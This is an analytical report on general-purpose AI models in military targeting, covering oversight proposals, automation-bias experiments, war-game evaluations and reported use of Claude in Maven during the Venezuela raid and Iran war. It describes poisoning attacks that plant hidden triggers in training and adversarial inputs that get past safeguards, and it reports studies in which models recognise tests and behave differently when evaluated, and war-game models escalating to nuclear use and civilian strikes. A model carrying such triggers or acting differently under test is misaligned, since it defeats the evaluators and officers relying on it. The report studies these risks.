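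The drafters could still affect decision support through how they define human control. If the text said that a person must understand the reasons for an attack and have time to reject it, a government could hardly treat a hurried approval as human control. An army that wanted to keep its system outside the rules would then have to give its officers a real decision to make. But the convention has no inspectors, so other countries would have to rely on the army's own account.

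### A precedent for inspecting secret programs

Civilians already inspect one of the most secret parts of American defense, the plants where the Department of Energy makes and maintains the country's nuclear warheads. For decades the department judged the safety of its own plants. In 1988, after a series of safety failures, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president nominates its members, up to five, and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to the same party.

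The board has security-cleared staff, some of whom work permanently at the weapons sites. It reviews the designs of new plants, investigates accidents, and can subpoena witnesses and documents. It can't fine anyone or close a plant, but it sends recommendations to the secretary of energy, who must accept or reject them in writing. The board publishes its recommendations and the replies, except for classified material. If it finds a severe and imminent danger, it also tells the president.

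In 2009, for example, the board publicly warned that an earthquake followed by a fire at the Los Alamos plutonium plant could expose people nearby to far more radiation than the department's guidelines allowed. The warning did not reveal how to build a warhead. The department accepted the recommendation and worked to strengthen the building and remove material that could burn.

A similar board for military AI could check whether the Pentagon had tested a model before targeting staff used it, whether the logs were complete, and how often officers rejected the model's recommendations. It would not need to approve targets, just as the nuclear board has no say in where warheads are aimed. It would also be much better placed than a developer to evaluate the model, because it could compare the model's answers with what actually happened.

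The comparison with nuclear safety oversight has limits. People under an American airstrike abroad can't vote or complain to a senator, as people who live near Los Alamos can. A plutonium plant also stays much the same for decades, whereas the Pentagon wants to adopt new AI models within weeks. Nuclear engineers can compare a radiation dose with an agreed limit, but there is no agreed limit on how many wrong recommendations a targeting model may make. An AI board would therefore have to develop its own standards before it could say that a system had failed to meet them.

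Access depends on politics as well as law. In 2018 the Department of Energy issued an order that restricted what the nuclear board could see. The next year, Congress responded by strengthening the board's right of access. A president can also weaken an oversight board by dismissing its members. In January 2025 Trump dismissed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had examined secret surveillance programs, leaving it without a quorum. Congress would need to protect an AI board against both tactics, but the courts might not let Congress stop a president from dismissing members.

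### Secrecy and speed

The nuclear board's record is good evidence against the objection that civilians can't keep military secrets. A stronger objection is that a similar board for AI would find it harder to issue public reports. An enemy who read that a model mistakes certain trucks for missile launchers could park those trucks beside a hospital to draw a strike. The AI board would have to keep such findings classified and publish only general conclusions, perhaps that the Pentagon had skipped a test or ignored a warning. The public would then have to trust the inspectors, who would at least not be competing for a contract or defending an operation.

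Finding the inspectors would be difficult too. They would need a high security clearance, a good understanding of large language models and some knowledge of targeting. Few people have all three, and most of them probably already work for the Pentagon or its suppliers. The civilian safety institutes have some of the technical staff needed, but no right to enter a military headquarters.

The objection about speed is partly right. The UN took 13 years to decide to draft rules, and the Senate's proposals had not become law six months after its committee approved them. A statute can also outlast the problem it was written for. Bender worries that Congress would be slow to loosen restrictions as AI improves, and a maximum error rate set by law in 2026 might well be outdated by 2028.

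Congress can avoid much of this by writing laws about what people must do and leaving technical standards to an agency that can revise them. A duty to keep records does not go out of date when a new model appears, and neither does a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons. Logging would also take little of officers' time, since software does it automatically.

Inspection before use is harder during a war. If a commander needs a new model this week, a two-month review amounts to a refusal. Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act addresses a related problem by letting the Pentagon delay telling Congress about some uses when immediate disclosure would endanger national security. An AI board could similarly let the Pentagon use a model first and have inspectors examine it afterwards. The commander would get the model in time, but it might help choose hundreds of targets before anyone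 outside the military examined it.

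## The view that general-purpose models are unfit for targeting, and the tests that bear on it

Inspecting a model after soldiers have started using it makes sense only if such a model can be reliable enough for targeting. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute doubts that it can. She wrote *Mind the Gap* (2024) with her colleague Sarah Myers West and with Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal. The paper concludes that armed forces may have to keep commercial models out of military systems altogether.

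In experiments that bear on this conclusion, researchers have tested how models behave when they direct a simulated war and how often people accept a machine's wrong advice. The experiments used public models or made-up advisers in invented scenarios, so they are only indirect evidence about the software on military networks.

### The case against using them

Khlaaf and her co-authors think policymakers have worried too much about whether AI could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon, and too little about armed forces' current use of AI for surveillance and target selection.

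One of their objections is that outsiders can tamper with a commercial model. An attacker could plant text on websites that developers are likely to collect for training, or take a job rating a model's answers and deliberately give bad ratings. Either could leave a hidden trigger, so that the model behaves normally until a certain phrase appears. Attackers can also word an input so that a finished model gives a wrong answer or ignores its safeguards. Weapons builders normally guard against sabotage through traceability, recording where every part came from and who worked on it, but no developer can do this for a model trained on much of the web.

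A classified network keeps outsiders from typing questions into the model, but the model still reads captured documents and intercepted messages, which an enemy may have written to mislead it. A trigger planted during training is also still in the weights when the model is installed on the network. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might "poison" a new version of Claude, but outsiders could also try to poison any developer's model.

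Another objection is that commercial models learn from personal data that developers scraped from the web or bought from brokers. Attackers can recover some of this data by questioning a model, without having its weights, so an enemy could use a public model to find out about people it wants to track or kill. Khlaaf and colleagues add that attempts to make a model forget someone's data can expose that data. This is a good reason to train public models on less personal data, but it has little to do with whether a model will give an American officer a wrong answer.

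The most important objection to using general-purpose models for targeting concerns certification. Safety engineers judge a system against a specific claim that a test could disprove, such as "this program finds 95 percent of the tanks in daylight video". A general-purpose model has no fixed job and so comes with no such claim, so nobody can certify it for "targeting" in general. The Pentagon could still certify it for one defined task, such as listing every vehicle mentioned in a set of reports, and block all other uses. That would meet much of the objection but give up the flexibility that made a general-purpose model attractive.

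A model built only for the military would be easier to trace. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that it would still make mistakes, and that an enemy who could observe its answers might still extract what it had learned.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, also objects to unpredictable weapons. In 2021 it urged governments to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, along with those designed to attack people. A weapon controlled by a general-purpose model would probably fall under that ban, since even the model's developer can't fully explain its answers. The committee accepts that decision-support systems may inform the people who plan an attack, but says those people must make the legal judgments themselves. On this view, a targeting model is acceptable only if officers actually judge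 its recommendations.

### How often people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Horowitz and Kahn studied it in about 9,000 adults in nine countries in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. They then had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten pictures. After most answers, they received a second opinion, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random. They then changed their answer 23 percent of the time.

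People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch when the advice came from the AI. Their estimated chance of switching was 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for people with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. A short training course could therefore make an officer more trusting of AI advice.

Switching isn't always a mistake, because the advice was often right. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) examined cases where the AI gave wrong advice about pictures clear enough for participants to check. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. After adjusting for differences such as skill at the task, they estimated that the cadets accepted wrong advice 8.3 percent of the time and the civilians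 18.2 percent.

The cadets also switched more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent of cases) than when they described it as "still undergoing testing" (4.6 percent). The description made almost no difference to the civilians.

These results are encouraging, but the experiment was easier than targeting. Participants had to answer before seeing the advice, whereas software that ranks targets usually gives its answer first. They could also check the advice by looking at the picture again, but an officer can't check a summary of 200 intercepted phone calls in ten seconds. The cadets' respect for testing is useful only if the model has been tested. If the Pentagon installs a model within 30 days of its release, as Hegseth wants, officers who assume that it has passed thorough tests may trust it too much.

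### Models in simulated wars

Automation bias matters more when the advice is often bad. Researchers first studied how often models give bad advice by using war games. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) describes simulations in which five language models directed eight countries that could negotiate, arm themselves or attack. The models tended to escalate conflicts, in ways that were hard to predict.

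That study had no human players to compare the models with. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared human experts with models simulating teams of experts in a two-move game about a crisis between the US and China. The people and the models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the rest, the results depended on the model. A model's aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers had it write out a team's discussion or only asked for the team's decision. The models in both studies are now several generations old, so the exact results are mostly of historical interest.

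Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a longer contest with newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He set Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises lasting 329 turns in total. Two models led rival nuclear powers in each game. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, and the simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident.

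The table shows the share of games in which each model reached a given level of escalation.

| Model | Tactical use of nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because a simulated accident pushed a less extreme choice to the top of the scale. Gemini deliberately chose it once. No model picked any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent, even when losing.

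Officers often choose targets under time pressure, so the most useful result for targeting is that GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadline may not explain the whole change, because the scenarios also differed in other ways. But a tester who had run only the games without a deadline would have concluded that GPT-5.2 was cautious.

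Payne's models played heads of state, a role far removed from ranking buildings for a planner. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, came closer to targeting by counting what the models attacked. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 directed countries through 90 simulated crises set in three regions. All three attacked civilian objects, which the law of armed conflict forbids, with breach rates of 16.7 to 66.7 percent. Llama ordered an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini. The models also accepted more civilian harm as a crisis went on, with the average score for expected civilian casualties rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

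These models are old too, and Drinkall tested the public versions. But the gap between Llama and Gemini suggests a problem with Emil Michael's proposal to rely on a second supplier when one model refuses, because the replacement may answer every request and still recommend worse targets.

### Which civilian findings carry over

Safety institutes and independent firms test the public versions of current models far more thoroughly than these researchers could. Some of their findings, such as that models tend to guess when they lack information, probably apply to military copies too, because adding military vocabulary or reducing refusals would not by itself correct that tendency.

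The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this tendency with difficult factual questions. It looks at the questions a model fails to answer correctly and calculates how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the rate at 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, at its maximum effort setting. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. The Pentagon has adopted both ChatGPT and Gemini, though the versions on its networks may differ from those tested.

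When GPT-6.2 Astra did not answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59 percent of the time and admitted ignorance the rest of the time, so its error rate across all questions is lower than 59 percent. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. A model with a rate of 59 percent would give about 12 wrong answers and admit ignorance on the other 8 questions, while a model with a rate of 4 percent would give about one wrong answer. An analyst who asks which unit occupies a building is much safer with the second model, although both know the same amount.

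Reassuring findings about a civilian model are less likely to hold for its military version than worrying ones. A safety institute may report that a model refuses to help with dangerous tasks, but the military version may have had further training to refuse less, and the Pentagon has asked OpenAI for a model that rarely refuses. Refusal tests also address misuse, whereas an officer choosing targets is an authorised user, so the main danger is that the model complies but gives a wrong answer.

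The data also differ. Civilian tests use mostly public material, while a targeting model reads intercepted calls, sensor reports and documents that an enemy may have faked. Current models handle many new tasks well, so Khlaaf and colleagues go too far in claiming that neural networks can't solve tasks outside their training data. But a good score on genuine documents is still weak evidence of how well a model will handle documents written to deceive.

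Another difficulty is that models can often tell when they are being tested. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in a UK government test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This matters because there is good evidence that models behave differently when they think they are being tested.

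In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models to act as a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios varied the chance of success, public support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. Each model rated every scenario 20 times, and in 10 of those runs the prompt began with the added sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". That sentence cut the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3. Ratings fell for all 20 models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's fell from 26.8 to almost zero.

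The sentence also changed which facts affected the ratings most. The chance of success had the largest effect for 17 models without the sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 models with it. This was mostly because the models gave less weight to success and public support; the weight they gave to civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall. A tester who saw only the ratings made with the sentence could easily overestimate the priority the models give to civilians in ordinary use.

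In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI's own researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents handled a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. By contrast, all six models handled these situations less well in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them what the test was for did change their scores, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the scores in opposite directions.

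The two studies are fairly consistent, because Chupilkin's extra sentence also revealed what the test was for. They suggest that the models respond more to what a test seems to reward than to being tested. A military evaluation obviously about civilian casualties could therefore make a model look more careful than it would be in daily use, and a confusing one could make it look worse.

### Replies to the unfitness argument

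Supporters of military use can fairly object that war games are artificial. Payne agrees that his were, and notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Some of his scenarios included the line "this opportunity may not come again", which encourages an attack. A model that plays an aggressive leader well may only be following its prompt. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes two simple changes that greatly reduced escalation in an earlier war game, and concludes that calls to restrict such models are premature. But if a few instructions can make a model less aggressive, others can do the opposite, so whoever writes the standing instructions for a targeting application may influence its recommendations more than the officer who reads them.

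People also make deadly mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after their combat system had correctly identified it as civilian. Kahn and colleagues cite this as a case of people wrongly distrusting a machine. In their own experiment, both cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, though some may just have been confident in their first answer. A fair test would therefore compare officers who have the model with similar officers who don't, rather than compare the model with a perfect analyst. Even so, a model's blind spot affects more cases than an analyst's, because every headquarters that uses the model shares it.

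Models improve quickly, so the way GPT-4o chose targets is a poor guide to how a 2026 model would. But the newer models Payne tested still escalated readily, and one of the strongest models of November 2026 still guesses more often than it admits ignorance. Better models may also make human checking worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was consistently very accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 500 good recommendations in a row is unlikely to examine the next one closely.

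The most persuasive reply is that these models are used for many different tasks, and most of the evidence concerns tasks they aren't used for. An analyst can check a summary against the original report, but recommending a target involves weighing military advantage against civilian harm, and there is often no agreed right answer. The case against using the models is therefore much stronger for recommending targets than for summarising reports.

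But a summary can be just as dangerous if nobody has time to read the original. Suppose a model condenses 30 pages about a warehouse and omits one line saying that families sleep there. The officer who approves the strike has made the decision personally, as the Red Cross requires, but without knowing about the families.

### A test that would settle most of it

A convincing test would begin with one narrow task, such as finding signs of civilians in reports about a proposed target. Testers would decide in advance how many misses were too many. They would test the version of the model that soldiers use, in the same application and with the same standing instructions.

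The model would then work on live cases while analysts did their jobs as usual. Software would record the model's answers without showing them to the analysts, so no one would act on them. Reviewers would later find out what had been at each site and compare that with the model's answers. Because the material would be real and arrive in the usual way, little in it would lead the model to respond as though it were being tested.

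A separate trial would measure the officers' decisions. Testers would randomly assign officers to work through old cases with or without the model, under realistic deadlines, and would plant some wrong recommendations. They would then compare how many protected sites each group would have attacked. If officers with the model did clearly better and caught most of the planted errors, it would be hard to keep calling the model unfit for that task. If they did worse, Michael could hardly argue that commanders need it.

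Testers would need many cases. If they find no serious errors in 300 representative cases, they can be 95 percent confident only that the true error rate is below about 1 percent. In a campaign against 3,000 targets, that would still allow up to 30 serious errors. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent, they would need about 3,000 cases without a serious error. They would also have to repeat at least part of the work for each new model, which would be difficult within Hegseth's 30 days.

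Even this test would not answer the objection about tampering. An attacker who plants a hidden trigger would choose one that testers are unlikely to set off, so a compromised model could pass every trial. The only remedies are knowing much more about where the training data came from or limiting what a compromised model could do.

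## What is publicly known about general-purpose models in military targeting

The Pentagon has published no test of this kind for the Maven Smart System, its main targeting platform. The public evidence on general-purpose models in targeting consists of officials' speeches, court files, contracts and press reports. It establishes that Claude was part of Maven when the US attacked Iran in February 2026, but provides much less detail about what Claude did there.

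### How the Maven Smart System works

The most detailed public description is CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It draws on Pentagon demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and a book about Project Maven by the journalist Katrina Manson. Suppose an officer is looking for a mobile missile launcher:

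1. Maven collects satellite images, drone video, radar data, intercepted signals and documents, and puts them on one map. Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, fed it from 179 sources in 2024 and has since added more.
2. Image-recognition models search the pictures for objects such as vehicles and put a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst confirms or corrects the label.
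3. The analyst can question a language model about the results in plain English. The model can summarise documents, look for patterns in thousands of detections over time, and propose courses of action.
4. A recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft or other units that could attack the launcher. The officer compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
5. The officer picks one and orders the strike on the same screen, then watches the result through the same sensors.

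Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the system can then read the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

People also make decisions before the order in the last step. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), following Shashank Joshi of The Economist, outlines the longer process that targets go through in a planned campaign. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools. A specialist matches targets to munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes. Planners turn the database into a war plan, which operations staff turn into orders for individual units. Software can speed up several of these stages, though Pentagon policy still requires people to select every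 target.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that targeting used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. This was slow and probably led to mistakes, but each handover also gave someone else a chance to question the target. The Pentagon hasn't said whether it replaced the handovers with other checks.

### What the language model adds

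Much of what press coverage credits to Claude predates it. Maven's tools for combining data and assessing damage are older than large language models, as Defense One points out, and so is its image recognition. Maven was also spreading before Claude arrived. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that in May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands. Palantir announced six months later that it would bring Claude to classified networks.

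The best-known figure for Maven's efficiency comes from exercises in the same period. In 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. That gain can't be due to Claude. Much of it probably came from putting all the data in one place, since Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, says analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data.

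The language model seems mainly to make this material easier to search and question. According to CSIS, Palantir's documents list one tool for analysing files that users upload, one for giving assistants access to an organisation's own information, and one for building functions without writing code. A language model also helps staff look up the rules on sharing intelligence with allies. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intent. An unnamed official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition, but CSIS gives no measurements to support either figure.

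In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, an analyst asks an assistant about battlefield conditions, receives several courses of action, and starts to carry one out. The demonstration showed features that Palantir was still planning. In March 2026 the company described a language model that read detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps. A demonstration can show that the software can do this, but not that officers rely on it in a war.

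Reports that mention only "AI" are harder to interpret. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, lists estimating collateral damage among the tasks that AI tools perform or support. That description could cover either a program that calculates blast effects from a bomb's weight and a building's structure or a language model that estimates how many people are inside.

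### Venezuela, January 2026

The operation to capture Nicolás Maduro on 3 January included bombing several sites in Caracas. On 13 February the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the US military had used Claude in the operation through Palantir. The article, which the Greek newspaper To Vima carried, did not specify what Claude did, but noted that such tools can do anything from summarising documents to controlling drones. The Pentagon declined to comment, and Anthropic would not confirm or deny that Claude was used. Reuters could not immediately verify the story (*US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026).

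Axios then reported that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's part in planning and carrying out the raid, according to *The Cost of Conscience* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Anthropic called its question to Palantir routine.

Better evidence comes from Emil Michael, whom Fortune (2026) quoted as fearing a refusal in "the next fight like this one". That fear makes little sense unless Claude had some part in this one. The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit cited a dispute over an overseas operation, which also suggests that Claude has played some part in military operations.

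Claude's involvement is therefore fairly well established, but these accounts don't show what it was used for. None of them says that Claude chose any of the sites in Caracas. They are equally consistent with a planner using it to translate intercepted messages or compare routes.

The Journal pointed out that Anthropic's guidelines forbid using Claude to facilitate violence. But the Pentagon worked under a looser policy, so the raid may not have broken the rules that applied to it.

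### Iran, from 28 February 2026

The US and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Officials have been much more open about AI in this war than in the Venezuelan operation, at least in general terms. Manson (2026) reports in *War Games* that Central Command told Bloomberg it was using a range of AI tools to manage enormous amounts of data, and that the US hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Most other accounts give a figure of more than 1,000.

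On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said American forces had hit more than 5,500 targets. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* quotes him as saying that AI tools turned work that once took hours or days "into seconds". He said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", but did not name any AI system. The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* reports that Cooper repeated at a Pentagon briefing in April that "humans are always in the loop".

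The White House announced on 8 April that the US had struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Klare lists 1,500 air-defense targets, 1,450 industrial targets and more than 2,000 command-and-control targets among them. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Stanley credited Maven in September with helping to strike all 13,000.

These numbers are weaker evidence about AI than they look. The first day's 1,000 strikes came after a period of planning, so officers didn't necessarily choose and approve all the targets within those 24 hours. The later pace is more informative. It averaged a little under 500 targets a day up to Cooper's March statement and about 290 a day over the rest of the 38 days. That is still very fast, but many teams worked in parallel, so nobody can calculate from it how long an officer spent on each target.

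It is also unclear how much of the pace is due to Maven. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But RTÉ's *'Tech bros are going to war'* cites experts who put the first day at only about twice the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, long before Maven existed. The number of available aircraft and missiles also limits how many targets an air force can hit.

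### What Claude did in Iran

The most specific account of Claude's role appeared in the Washington Post in the first week of the war. Three people familiar with Maven told the newspaper that the system was providing real-time targeting and prioritizing targets. Two of them said that planners in most parts of the military had come to use Claude with Maven every day, according to The News' reprint of the story's opening, *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). Two also said that, while the US was planning a possible attack, Maven "powered by Claude" had suggested hundreds of targets, ranked them by importance and given their precise coordinates.

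Defense One, following Joshi, instead reports that Claude helps coordinate Maven's other parts, much like a sophisticated interface, but does not directly recommend targets. On this account, Claude is an add-on that Maven could operate without.

The two accounts may describe the same thing. A planner might ask for every air-defense site near the coast, with the most dangerous first. Claude might then search a target database, collect detections from the image-recognition models and rank the results. One person could say that Claude suggested the targets, and another that it merely fetched them. Either way, a mistake by Claude could move a doubtful site to the top of the list. The Post's sources don't say which part of the system produced the coordinates or the ranking.

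The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Guardian report that Palantir's system recommends weapons, based on stocks and past performance against similar targets, and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, repeats the claim about legal assessment but says only that the Pentagon is "reportedly" doing this. If a language model drafts the legal assessment, it takes over part of the lawyer's work in the process Joshi describes. But the automated reasoning could also be a simple check against the no-strike list, which would be a useful safeguard.

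Anthropic can't determine whether the Pentagon uses Claude for targeting, because it can't see the Pentagon's prompts. Its statement of 26 February listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the government's uses of Claude. These could include targeting, but the statement doesn't mention it.

Michael has said that Maven no longer uses Claude, which also confirms that it once did. According to Vincent, he told reporters that Maven's users have tried both Grok and ChatGPT and found Grok "way faster" than ChatGPT or Claude. The public accounts of Claude in Maven are therefore out of date, and there is no comparable account of what Claude's replacements do.

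Harper reports that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Most of these users probably don't choose targets, since Maven also displays the positions of friendly forces and helps with planning.

### Other armed forces

The best evidence from outside the US concerns Israel. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The military used commercial AI to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, and could check the results against its own targeting systems. A mistranslation could therefore affect who was targeted even if no language model recommended targets.

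Israel's Unit 8200 has also worked on its own language model. +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian reported in March 2025 that the unit was training it on intercepted Arabic conversations, many of them between Palestinians in the occupied territories. Analysts could then ask it about people whose calls the unit had recorded. Some of the reporting relies on a named source, a former military intelligence technologist who had described the project at a public conference. The unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and it is unclear whether the model has entered service.

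Israel built its best-known AI targeting systems, Lavender and Gospel, for specific jobs, so they are not general-purpose models. Lavender scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, and Gospel recommended buildings and other structures to attack. Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours* says Israeli forces largely ignored Lavender's 10 percent rate of false positives, but that rate is little help in estimating how often a language model would be wrong.

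The evidence about China consists mainly of what its armed forces want to buy. In October 2025, a Reuters review of procurement records identified a dozen military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. The review also described a DeepSeek-based system that researchers at Xi'an Technological University said had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. A tender is evidence of an army's interest in a product but doesn't establish that the army has used it to choose a target. The number of tenders may also understate use, because an army can run open-weight models without buying them.

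Ukraine received a "basic" version of Maven after Russia's invasion in 2022, according to Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm in war. The software used image recognition to find Russian vehicles, people and buildings, with mixed results. A Ukrainian weapons maker told Air Force Times that autonomous targeting works for large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged", which suggests that camouflage was one reason for the mixed results. In 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone called the V2U that finds targets with an onboard computer. Public accounts of both armies mostly concern image-recognition software like this, not language models.

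### How strong the evidence is

Official statements are good evidence that the Pentagon uses Maven, but the officials who make them are also promoting it. Stanley described Maven as "revolutionary" at a conference held by Palantir, which sells it. At the September event where Stanley praised Maven's record in Iran, another official said money for secure data centres was a legislative priority. The judges in Anthropic's two cases had no reason to promote Maven, but they were deciding a contract dispute and did not examine how officers choose targets.

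| Claim | Best public evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The US struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days with Maven's help | Official statements: the White House count in Klare and Stanley in Harper | Strong on Maven's involvement; no independent count of the targets |
| The Pentagon used Claude in connection with military operations from 2024 | Court record: April order of the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit | Strong, but gives no details of Claude's tasks |
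| The Pentagon bought wider access to Maven in 2024 | Contract: Albon | Strong on the purchase; no information on use in strikes |
| Maven ran on Claude until some point in 2026 | Named source: Michael in Vincent | Strong, but without an exact date |
| Claude had a part in the Venezuela raid | Anonymous sources in the Journal, supported by a named source, Michael | Fairly strong; task unknown |
| Maven with Claude suggested and ranked hundreds of targets in Iran | Anonymous sources: two people who spoke to the Post | Moderate; Defense One disputes Claude's part |
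| Language models make targeting five times faster | Anonymous source: one official in Manson's book | Weak |
| Israel used commercial models on intercepted communications | Internal documents, and named and anonymous sources | Fairly strong on translation; weak on any particular strike |
| China's armed forces sought DeepSeek models | Contract documents: tenders | Strong on interest; weak on use in targeting |

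### What remains unknown

The most important unknown is how often a model's suggestion became a strike. The Post's "hundreds" of suggestions can't account for most of the 13,000 targets, since even 900 would be only 7 percent. But the Post's count covers the planning before the war, and no one has published a total for the weeks that followed. Many targets may have come from databases that intelligence staff had built over years, with or without a language model's help.

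A useful answer would need to include how many targets the model suggested, how many of those the officers rejected or changed, how many they attacked, and how long they spent on each. The approval rate alone would be hard to interpret. If officers approved 98 percent of the suggestions, the model might have been very accurate, or the officers might have been too rushed to check them. Only a later check of what was at each site could distinguish the two. The Pentagon's inquiry into the bombing of a school in Minab could provide such a check for one site, but it was still unpublished in October. Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to a Bloomberg report cited in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

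Even accurate suggestions might not help win a war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, as saying that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region.

It is also unclear what officers reviewed before giving the human approval that Cooper described. They might have opened the original images and reports for each target, or read a summary that the model wrote. RUSI likewise concludes that the degree of human oversight in Iran is unclear. The Pentagon can probably answer much of this from its own logs.

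## Whether AI-assisted targeting has harmed more civilians

The argument about civilian harm also centers on how closely officers check recommendations. Supporters of AI targeting say it makes strikes more accurate because software can compare a proposed target with far more images and reports than a tired analyst can. Critics say it produces targets faster than people can check them, so people miss mistakes that a slower process would have caught.

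AI-assisted targeting could make each strike safer and still harm more civilians overall. If AI halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong building but lets an air force carry out ten times as many strikes, the air force hits five times as many wrong buildings. The public evidence comes mostly from a disastrous strike in Iran, a study of American strikes in Somalia and accounts by Israeli intelligence officers.

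### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the war with Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, while children were in class. The school is next to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) identifies the compound's occupant as a missile brigade of the IRGC's navy.

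The school was once inside the compound, but satellite images show that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). American intelligence agencies therefore had at least nine years to notice the change.

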